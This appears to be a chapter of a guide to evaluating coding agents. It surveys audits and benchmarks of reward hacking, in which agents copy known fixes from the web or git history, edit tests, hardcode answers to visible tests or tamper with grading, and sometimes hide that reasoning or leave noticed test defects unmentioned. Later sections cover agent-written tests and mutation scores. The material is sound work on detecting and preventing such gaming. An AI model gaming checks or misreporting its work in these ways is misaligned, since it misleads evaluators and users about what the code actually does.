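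> We tested how often Agent A fixes reported bugs in open-source Python projects when it submits one patch and gets no feedback. Agent A is Model X (version 2026-10-14) in Harness Y 3.2, with high reasoning effort and otherwise default settings. We ran it four times on each of the 200 tasks in Benchmark Z 1.2, between 2 and 6 November 2026. Each attempt had 60 minutes, 8 processors and no limit on turns, tokens or cost. We guaranteed each container 8 GB of memory and stopped it at 24 GB. The agent could reach only the model's server, and we removed all later git history. We graded every patch in a fresh container. The agent ran out of time in 31 attempts, and we graded those patches as they stood. We reran 6 attempts that failed because of faults in our servers. Agent A's pass@1 was 70.0% (95% interval 64.3% to 75.7%). It solved 80.0% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and 60.0%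 on all four. An attempt cost $2.40 and took 18 minutes on average. Agent B, which uses a different model under the same conditions, had a pass@1 of 66.0%. The paired difference was 4.0 points (95% interval 0.9 to 7.1). We reviewed random samples of 50 passing and 50 failing patches. Two of the passing patches were wrong and five of the failing ones were correct. We have published the prompts, patches, trajectories and results for every attempt.

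## Finding passes that were not earned

Even when the tests are fair and the evaluator has fixed the conditions, an agent can pass without solving the task, for example by finding the developer's fix online and copying it. Getting credit from the grader while bypassing the intended task is called reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. Coding agents often train on test results, so they can learn shortcuts that pass tests as well as ways to write good code.

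An unearned pass is one that doesn't reflect a real solution. Some come from reward hacking, and others from weak tests that accept honest but incomplete work. A copied fix is usually correct code, so evaluators have to read the trajectory as well as the patch to catch it.

### Kinds of shortcut

Most shortcuts belong to one of four groups:

- Retrieving a known fix, from the repository's later history, another copy of the project or the web.
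- Altering the tests that the code is supposed to pass.
- Fitting code to visible tests, so that it gives the right answers on those inputs and few others.
- Interfering with grading, by changing the software that runs the tests or records the results.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team counted cases of such behaviour while training one of its models. An attempt can appear in more than one row.

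| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up the fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving another copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Interfering with grading | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The average pass rate was 60.0%, so only two of the behaviours had above-average pass rates. Searching the commit history rarely helped, probably because the Qwen Team had already removed later commits. The low pass rates in the other rows don't prove that shortcuts hurt performance, since agents may try them mostly on hard tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found this pattern on 20 unpublished tasks where agents couldn't access the fix. Agents searched for it on 18 of them, and the other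 two were among the easiest by Gui's measure.

The Qwen Team then filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored trajectories for shortcuts during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, hacked passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of attempts, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The overall resolve rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone who saw only that figure would have thought the model had become worse.

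People who submit agents to a leaderboard can cheat too, and Terminal-Bench treats this separately from reward hacking. An attempt scores zero if the agent hacks the task, but Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission if the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. Submitters have to provide a trajectory for every pass. A judging agent reads them all, and submitters can challenge its verdicts.

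Several incidents led to these rules. The agent OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, for which its maker apologised. Another agent, Pilot, came with the benchmark's test files, which its maker described as an accident. ForgeCode's agent had in several cases copied a solution from the internet into its notes, and the leaderboard team changed those scores to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 22 points higher in ForgeCode than in Claude Code. Retrieved solutions may account for some of that difference, but Terminal-Bench's announcement gives no corrected total.

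### Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8

Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved known fixes on SWE-Bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). It collected 731 trajectories from the model at its highest effort setting. An auditing agent read each task and trajectory, without seeing whether the run had passed, and decided whether Opus had retrieved the answer.

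In 57% of the trajectories, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's later history, which Cursor's copies of the tasks still contained. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix. Cursor then removed the history and blocked network access except for package downloads, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

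The score fell much less than the retrieval rate might lead us to expect. A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes, and Opus retrieved the fix in about 401 of them (63%). The sealed run had about 534 passes, or 103 fewer. If all the lost passes were among those 401, Opus solved the other 298 (74%) without retrieving the fix. It seems to have looked up many answers that it could have worked out.

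That estimate is rough. Opus may have remembered some of the fixes from training, and package downloads may still have let it reach newer versions of a project's code. Either would make the fall too small. Blocking the web also removed access to documentation, which may have prevented some honest passes and made the fall too large. Random variation between runs could shift the estimate in either direction.

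The retrieval rate shows how many passes are poor evidence of ability, while the fall estimates how much access raised the score. An evaluator who confuses them can get the score badly wrong, as four ways of treating the 401 passes show:

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 87.1% |
| Count them as failures | 32.3% |
| Leave those tasks out | 71.5% |
| Run all the tasks again without access | 73.0% |

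Counting these passes as failures assumes that Opus couldn't have solved any task whose answer it looked up. Leaving the tasks out happens to give nearly the same score as the sealed run, but it would give too high a score for an agent that looked up answers mainly on hard tasks. Of the four options, only a new run tests what the agent can do without access to the fix.

The choice of how to score cheating matters even more when there are few tasks. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can usually complete, at 11.3 hours when counting attempts that involved cheating as failures. The estimate was 71 hours when discarding those attempts and over 270 hours when counting them as successes.

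Cursor competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Jain uses the audit to argue for private benchmarks such as Cursor's own. Jain doesn't report any human check of the auditing agent. But the fall in scores doesn't depend on the auditor, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell the most, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by less than a point.

Sealing the environment can therefore change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 points in the sealed environment.

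Cursor also saw more attempts at reward hacking when its prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In Gui's sealed tasks, Opus 4.8 almost never tried to find the fix, and Gui concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. Cursor's results for the same model are strong evidence against that conclusion. Gui's agents had a different prompt, no web access and no permission to edit files, so they may behave differently in ordinary runs.

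### Scale AI's audit of 3,810 passes

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, audited passing trajectories from five benchmarks. A program first flagged suspicious signs, such as access to later git history. One language model then labelled each pass, a second generated arguments against the label, and a third resolved disagreements.

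A pass is unearned if the solution doesn't show the ability that the task is meant to test. Luo and colleagues call it a violation only if the trajectory also provides evidence of three things:

- Mechanism: the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- Intent: the agent did this knowingly, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- Grade relevance: the act affected the grade or was meant to.

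For example, one agent that had to write tests for a project downloaded the project's own version of the test file and copied its structure and expected values, which was a violation. Another wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading criteria required an existing one. The benchmark shouldn't have accepted this work, but nothing suggested that the agent was trying to exploit the grader.

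Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the two older models had both passed. For the newest model, they used only those of these tasks that it also passed.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
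| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The drops in violation rate for the newest models could partly be a selection effect. When a model stops copying fixes, it may fail the tasks it used to copy, and those tasks drop out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 66.7%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the 62-point drop. Selection explains even less of the drop for OpenAI's models. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had committed violations on all eight tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed, its rate on the other 96 would still have been 66%.

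These figures also support the reading of Cursor's audit. Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had committed a violation, without committing one itself, so when a model copies a fix, it often doesn't need to.

Luo and colleagues don't conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the problem. Most of the violations that disappeared had involved git history, and the runs differed in how much history and network access they allowed. A newer model with less access would have had fewer chances to commit a violation, even if its tendencies hadn't changed.

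The rates also can't be generalized to the whole benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 of their tasks, whereas GPT-5 had resolved only 41.8% of the public tasks in the original tests, so the 104 are unlikely to be typical of the benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate was above 13%.

Reporting only violations can make a model look better than it is. GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on 2% of its tasks, but 28% of its passes were unearned for other reasons. The OpenAI models' combined rates were 30%, 70% and 4%.

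The human check on these labels was weak. Two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories themselves and agreed on 34 (87%) about whether the pass was legitimate. Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*),

so *E* was about 83%. Chance agreement is this high when nearly all cases get the same label, which leaves few cases to show whether people can tell an unearned pass from a legitimate one. With unearned passes split into violations and others, the researchers agreed on 31 trajectories, and kappa was 0.54. The automated labels matched all 31, but these were the cases clear enough for both people to agree. In every disagreement, the same researcher was the stricter one. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though it would take a very large error to produce a fall from 73% to 11%.

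Intent is especially hard to judge because models differ in how much reasoning they show. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no visible reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden act in 40% of its cases. Auditors who rely on written reasoning will be more lenient towards models that write little of it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has a better rule, under which auditors count an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show an intent to exploit. They can use written reasoning as supporting evidence but don't need it.

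### Benchmarks built to expose gaming

Auditors can avoid some of these judgements by designing tasks that expose shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that they contradict the task description. In one version, a test expects a wrong result, and in another, two checks expect different results for the same input. The instructions tell agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so the ideal score is 0%.

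GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks whose tests expected a wrong result and 54% of those whose tests conflicted. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the tasks with conflicting tests. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of shortcuts.

These rates are more relevant to everyday work, where an agent can usually read and change a project's tests. They don't estimate how often agents cheat on SWE-bench, which hides the fail-to-pass tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored the honest passes and prevented edits, though not other shortcuts.

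Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short contest problems, but only from 66% to 54% in the larger SWE-bench repositories. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help worked better there, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

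*EvilGenie* compares ways of detecting shortcuts. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard contest problems. They put most of the tests for each problem in a file the agents could edit and held back up to ten. Code that fits only the visible tests should fail the held-out ones. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.

Reward hacking was rare on the 145 sound problems. Codex with GPT-5 did it on one, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 on three, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one. On the nine faulty problems, they did it on four, three and two, respectively. Gabor and colleagues also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common harness. They found no clear trend over time across all the models, although Anthropic's later reasoning models hacked less than its earlier ones.

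The held-out tests did not detect unearned passes reliably. Three of Claude's solutions worked for only some inputs but passed every test, while a few genuine solutions failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Language models that read the final code did better, and two of the seven made no mistakes on the sound problems. This test was small, with only 12 real cases to find, and easy, because each solution was a short program. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. One model accepted an agent's claim that its code kept "backward compatibility", although the code contradicted the task.

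*SpecBench* applies held-out tests to much larger programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs from scratch, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification says must work together. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is

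gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 points, depending on the method used to search for better versions of the program. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

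Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking, which is too broad. In one clear case of it, Codex was asked to build a compiler and wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected it over an earlier, genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from features that worked alone but failed together, which Zhao and colleagues say happens without deliberate hacking. A hurried but honest developer could leave the same gap. The results are better evidence that visible tests overstate how complete a program is than they are of reward hacking.

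### What a good developer does with a contradictory test

Developers sometimes find tests that contradict the task description in their ordinary work. A good developer would first find out which is wrong, since either may be out of date. They would then tell whoever is responsible, and perhaps propose a corrected test in the same pull request and explain the change to the reviewer. They wouldn't quietly write code whose only purpose is to make the test pass.

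*ImpossibleBench* can't fully measure this, because an agent that explains the contradiction gets the same score as one that simply fails. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied reporting directly. Eight models attempted the nine faulty *EvilGenie* problems five times each under several conditions. Some conditions gave the agent a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, and some gave it a written policy against hardcoding answers and editing the tests.

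| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One-sentence instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. Solve rates and costs didn't change detectably. Agents filed 154 reports across the two conditions that had the tool, and they named the actual defect in 153. The agent didn't hack in 98.7% of the runs with a report.

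Agents often noticed a defect and didn't mention it. They expressed a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all runs, but in the submitted answer in only 12%. The reporting tool was an obvious place to raise the concern, but even with both measures, agents used it in only 26% of runs.

The study doesn't show that a reporting tool would work as well in a large repository. It covers nine contest problems, and Gomez kept only models that hacked at least 8% of the time without either measure, so 23.6% is not a typical rate. The prompt also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Gomez didn't test the tool without that advice, so the advice may account for part of the effect. Gomez also counted any edit to the test files as hacking, including 70 runs in which the submitted solution was correct. A maintainer might have welcomed some of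 those edits if the agent had explained them.

A reporting tool also helps evaluators find faulty tasks, which they can repair before counting failures on them against the agent.

### An audit procedure

1. Decide what the agent may use, and put it in the prompt. Reading a library's documentation is normal work, while searching for this task's fix defeats the purpose of most benchmarks. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, found that such an instruction reduced reward hacking in a model at the AI company Poolside but didn't end it. It still makes a penalty fairer, because the agent can't have misunderstood the rule.

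2. Seal the environment. Remove later git history, other copies of the solution and newer versions of the program under repair. In one of Cursor's runs, the container had a version of the tool jq that already included the fix. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, inferred that someone had solved it, and began searching for the answer. Block the network too, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does, except for what the task needs.

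3. Have agents look for openings before the real run. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models had instructions to find shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, and they passed 409 (22%) without solving them. This shows what the tasks allow, which is different from how often agents do it unprompted. Planted shortcuts can help measure that. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has 89 tasks with shortcuts that trigger automatic detection.

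4. Review trajectories without showing the reviewer whether the run passed. Include failed runs if the question is how often agents attempt shortcuts. Two of Claude's three hardcoded solutions to the sound *EvilGenie* problems failed even the visible tests, so a review of passes alone would have missed them. Look especially closely after a sudden improvement. Poolside began its investigation when a model's SWE-Bench Pro score rose by about 20% over a weekend and its scores on other benchmarks didn't.

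5. Check the automated reviewer against people. Shortcuts are easy to miss in long records. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) collected 169 trajectories of research agents with natural or artificially inserted hacks, and the median one had 264 commands, of which one was a hack. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of real cases, wrongly flags a share *f* of clean ones and flags a share *F* overall, the true share is about (*F* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). With *s* = 50%, *f* = 2% and *F* = 10%, it is about 17%.

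6. Judge what the agent did, and list doubtful cases separately. *OWE-Bench* published 11 borderline cases that it didn't count. Poolside's agent once looked for a similar program while working on a graphics task and used it as inspiration, which a developer might reasonably do.

7. After a repair, replay the old shortcut and then run new attempts. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a fix in one repository's history, and the replay failed as intended. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. Check that an agent can still solve the task honestly, because a repair can also make it impossible. On a robot-modelling task, Claude Fable 5 passed once in three attempts after Luo and colleagues blocked the network, and the other models never passed.

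8. Report the sealed score, the share of reviewed passes that were unearned, and how the score treats them. Give the open-access score as well if there is one, since the difference helps readers interpret older results.

9. Measure what the restrictions cost. When Poolside tried to block GitHub, it found that its own software needed the site to install packages, and that agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there. Some tasks can't work offline at all. To estimate the cost, run the agent with and without web access on unpublished tasks that have no solution online. A fall in the score there can't come from losing a known fix, so it shows how much the agent relies on the web for legitimate help. If web research is part of the job the agent will do, use such tasks for the main evaluation and leave the web on.

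## Evaluating the tests and debugging that agents do themselves

When an agent works on a new bug, there are no hidden tests to grade its patch. The agent's own tests are often the main evidence that the patch works, so an evaluator may want to know how good they are.

Developers have three reasons to write a test for a bug. The test reproduces the bug, which shows that they have understood the report. It checks the fix, because it should fail before the change and pass afterwards. It also stays in the test suite, where it will fail if the bug returns. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (2026) examined 642 of these tests in 15 Python systems and found that 95% reproduce a single bug.

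A resolve rate doesn't measure any of the three. An agent that reproduced the bug and tested its fix gets the same credit as one that guessed correctly. Tests the agent adds to its patch don't count either, although a maintainer may care about them.

### The debugging cycle

Debugging usually follows five steps:

1. Reproduce the bug with code that triggers it on demand.
2. Locate the fault by working back from the visible failure to the place where the program first goes wrong.
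3. Form a hypothesis about the cause that is specific enough to disprove.
4. Change the code.
5. Rerun the reproduction and the existing tests. If something still fails, revise the hypothesis and repeat.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt with nearly the same steps. The prompt forbids the agent from editing anything until it can explain how the cause leads to the symptom.

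Agents can go wrong even after they find the right part of the code. In the task matplotlib-23476, a chart's resolution doubles when a program reloads it from saved data on an M1 Mac. The developer changed three lines in the code that saves the chart, but an agent changed four files of display code, where the problem becomes visible. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) studied 12 tasks, including this one, that had simple fixes but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they patched the symptom or misjudged how broad the fix should be. Some of these patches may have been graded too harshly, since OpenAI's audit found that tasks models keep failing often have unfair tests.

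### How often agents write tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) analysed 3,000 attempts by six models on SWE-bench Verified. The models all ran in mini-SWE-agent, which recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

The share of tasks on which a model wrote a new test file ranged from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 to 98.6% for MiniMax M2. Models that wrote more tests didn't necessarily resolve more tasks. GPT-5.2 resolved 71.8% of tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. But the count includes only Python files whose names mark them as tests, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work with other scripts or shell commands.

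Much of the code in these files didn't check anything automatically. An assertion such as `assert total == 12` fails if the value is wrong, while `print(total)` only displays the value for the model to read. Across the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, Chen, Peng and colleagues counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 prints that displayed a value, about five prints per assertion. Printing is a reasonable way to investigate a bug, but a test that only prints won't fail if the bug comes back.

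The researchers then changed the prompt for four models and ran all 500 tasks again. They asked two models to write tests and told the other two not to.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks with test files | Tasks solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
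| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. The tests may still have helped, because Kimi's 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests. The savings are much clearer. Kimi used about half as many input tokens when told not to write test files.

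Trying to improve an agent's reproduction tests, rather than adding more of them, did not increase the number of tasks it solved in one experiment. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced mini-SWE-agent's own reproduction step with each of three specialised test generators. With GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the original agent solved 74 and the modified versions solved 71, 71 and 73. These differences are small enough to be chance. When the researchers read the failures, they found that agents sometimes stopped as soon as the generated test passed, even though it covered only part of the bug.

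### A test that reproduces the bug but accepts a wrong patch

One of those failures was django-13512. Django's admin pages displayed Chinese characters in a certain kind of field as codes such as `\u4e2d`. The bug affected both the form for editing the field and the page that shows it read-only. The generated test checked only the form, and the agent fixed only the form.

| Version of the code | Form | Read-only page | Generated test | Correct verdict |
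|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Codes | Codes | Fails | Fail |
| Developer's patch | Characters | Characters | Passes | Pass |
| Agent's patch | Characters | Codes | Passes | Fail |

The test reproduces the bug, since it fails on the old code and passes with the developer's patch, but it also passes with the agent's partial fix. A second test for the read-only page would reject that fix. But if the second test compared the whole page with the developer's output, it could also reject a correct patch whose output differed only in spacing.

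A good test suite has to reproduce the bug, accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. A test can fail on the old code because of a typo rather than the bug, so *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes reproduction tests, also reviews whether each test fails for the reason given in the bug report.

### SWEPatchTest

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies all three checks to 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. It uses 82,579 patches from earlier agent runs, each labelled correct or wrong using the benchmark's official tests. The average task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. An agent writes a test suite for the issue, and the evaluator runs it on the old code, the reference patch and every collected patch.

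For task *i*, let *g*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the suite fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, and 0 otherwise. Let *c*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of correct patches it accepts and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> the share of wrong patches it rejects. The main score is

joint validation rate = share of tasks with *g*<sub>*i*</sub> = *c*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1.

| Model | Reproduces the bug | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | All three, without error |
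|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 50.20% | 88.57% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 62.19% | 83.74% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 66.76% | 85.91% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 40.64% | 80.24% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's suites reproduced the bug on 367 tasks but passed all three checks on only 57. Its lead over the two Claude models isn't statistically significant. The high rejection rates overstate how good the suites are, because a suite that fails on every version of the code, including the correct one, rejects all the wrong patches.

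The joint score is strict, since a test suite fails the task if it misjudges even one of about 133 patches. If a suite judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 133 right only about 7% of the time. The middle columns are better evidence of a practical problem, because they show that a team using GPT-5.6 Sol's tests to filter patches would throw away about half of the correct ones.

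Some of the supposed mistakes may come from the official tests. In one task, a setting in the web server Caddy should accept several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's suite ignored it. The suite also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require. The issue specifies neither the order nor the error. Lu and colleagues removed tasks with poor official tests, but this one remained. They also removed tasks on which a panel of agents consistently reproduced the bug, so the scores don't apply to ordinary issues.

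Learning to write better tests may also improve an agent's fixes. Lu and colleagues added examples of test writing to the training data of a small Qwen model, and its resolve rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 46.6% to 50.7%. Some of that gain could come simply from training on more data. When the amount of test-writing data was the same, selecting examples that passed all three checks, rather than just the reproduction check, improved resolve rates by at most one percentage point.

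An evaluator who has already run several agents on a benchmark can do a smaller version of this experiment, using those agents' patches as the pool. The only new work is to run each agent's tests on the patches.

### Mutation testing and TestSuiteBench

Mutation testing doesn't need a collection of patches. The evaluator makes many copies of a working program, puts one small bug in each, and runs the test suite on all of them. Each altered copy is a mutant, and the suite catches it if at least one test fails. Then

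mutation score = 100% × (mutants caught) / (all mutants).

Suppose a program admits people aged 18 or over with the condition `age >= 18`, and a mutant changes it to `age > 18`. Tests with ages 10 and 30 give the same results on both versions, so they miss the mutant. A test with age 18 catches it. If a suite catches 7 of 10 mutants, its score is 70%.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 165 command-line applications. An agent receives a detailed specification, but not the program, and writes a complete test suite. Each application has 74 mutants on average, and each mutant violates one requirement. The researchers discard any test that fails on the correct program before scoring, because otherwise a test that always failed would catch every mutant. In a separate experiment, the agents wrote the programs from the same specifications.

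| Model | Mutation score | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents' tests were mostly correct but left a lot unchecked. In the code-search tool ast-grep, for example, one command accepts several files, and a mutant ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one and missed it. When the researchers also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program, its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, because it could already predict most of the correct outputs but didn't test enough inputs.

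Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The agents' weak test suites support the part about verification, but the gap between 92% and 55% doesn't measure how much better agents are at building software than at testing it. Most mutants fail only one of the hundreds of reference tests, so a typical mutant would pass over 99% of them. A program that passes 92% may contain many such bugs.

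The scores also don't measure agents against developers, because coding agents wrote the reference suites. Those agents had access to the working programs, and the researchers chose mutants that the suites catch.

### Agents' unit tests compared with developers'

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, make that comparison on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the developers' tests, renamed parts of the code to make it harder to recognise, and asked three agents to write new suites: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Cursor with Grok 4.6, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each project had up to 120 mutants.

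| Measure | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Mutation score, projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Lines of code that the tests run | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Edge cases covered | 88.5% | 84.1% | 71.8% | 46.1% |
| Tests that still pass when functions do nothing | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
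| Mutants caught per test | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 8.40 |

The agents' test suites were more thorough than the developers' overall, but the gap was smaller on larger projects, and on the largest ones the developers' suites were about as thorough as Codex's. Developers also wrote fewer empty tests than Claude Code or Cursor did, and caught far more mutants per test.

That last result exaggerates how much better the developers' individual tests were. A suite of 300 tests can't catch more than 0.4 mutants per test when there are only 120 mutants, so the measure penalises large suites. Most of the developers' lead comes from C++, where they caught 21.28 mutants per test and Codex caught 1.96. In Python, the figures were 1.41 and 1.11.

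The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the developers. The researchers asked the agents for thorough suites covering edge cases, while the developers may have had other priorities. The agents may also have remembered some of the projects, even though the projects had been renamed. In a separate analysis of 675 runs, Codex sometimes wrote that it could draw on what it knew of a project's original tests.

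A test that enforces a bug can even raise the mutation score. The geometry library geometer calculates a circle's area as 2π*r*² instead of π*r*². In one run, Codex noticed the mistake in its reasoning, then wrote a test requiring an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, when the right answer is 4π. Codex had instructions to make the suite pass without changing the program. The test would catch mutants that alter the formula, because a mutation score treats the existing program as correct, but it would also fail once someone fixed the bug. Pasternak and colleagues found this or another badly chosen expected result in 11.1% of the 675 runs. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the assertions alongside the score.

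### Finding the cause of a bug

Some evaluations grade the agent's diagnosis of a bug instead of a patch. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. The agent reads an incident report and the old code, then names the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people independently marked the right blocks for each bug and then agreed on a final answer. The main score is the share of these blocks that the agent finds.

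GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 86.1% of the right files but only 72.6% of the right blocks. An agent could raise this score by naming a lot of code, so Jiang and colleagues also report precision, the share of named blocks that are right. Astra's precision was 46.0%.

The wording of the report made a large difference. Among reports with no useful record of where the program crashed, Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the text named a faulty method and 65.6% when it named none of the faulty code. Small choices early in a search also affected the result. On one bug in ZooKeeper, which coordinates other distributed systems, the successful runs searched a log for "Exception" and found the crucial error, while failed runs opened the same log but looked at other lines.

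Jiang and colleagues argue that agents rarely give up their first hypothesis. In only 26 of 124 runs, the agent ended by blaming files that weren't among the first two source files it opened. Agents moved away from their starting point more often in failed runs (17 of 44) than in successful ones (9 of 80). These results are consistent with the idea that agents seldom recover from a bad start, but they don't show that sticking to a first hypothesis is the reason. Most of the runs used older models.

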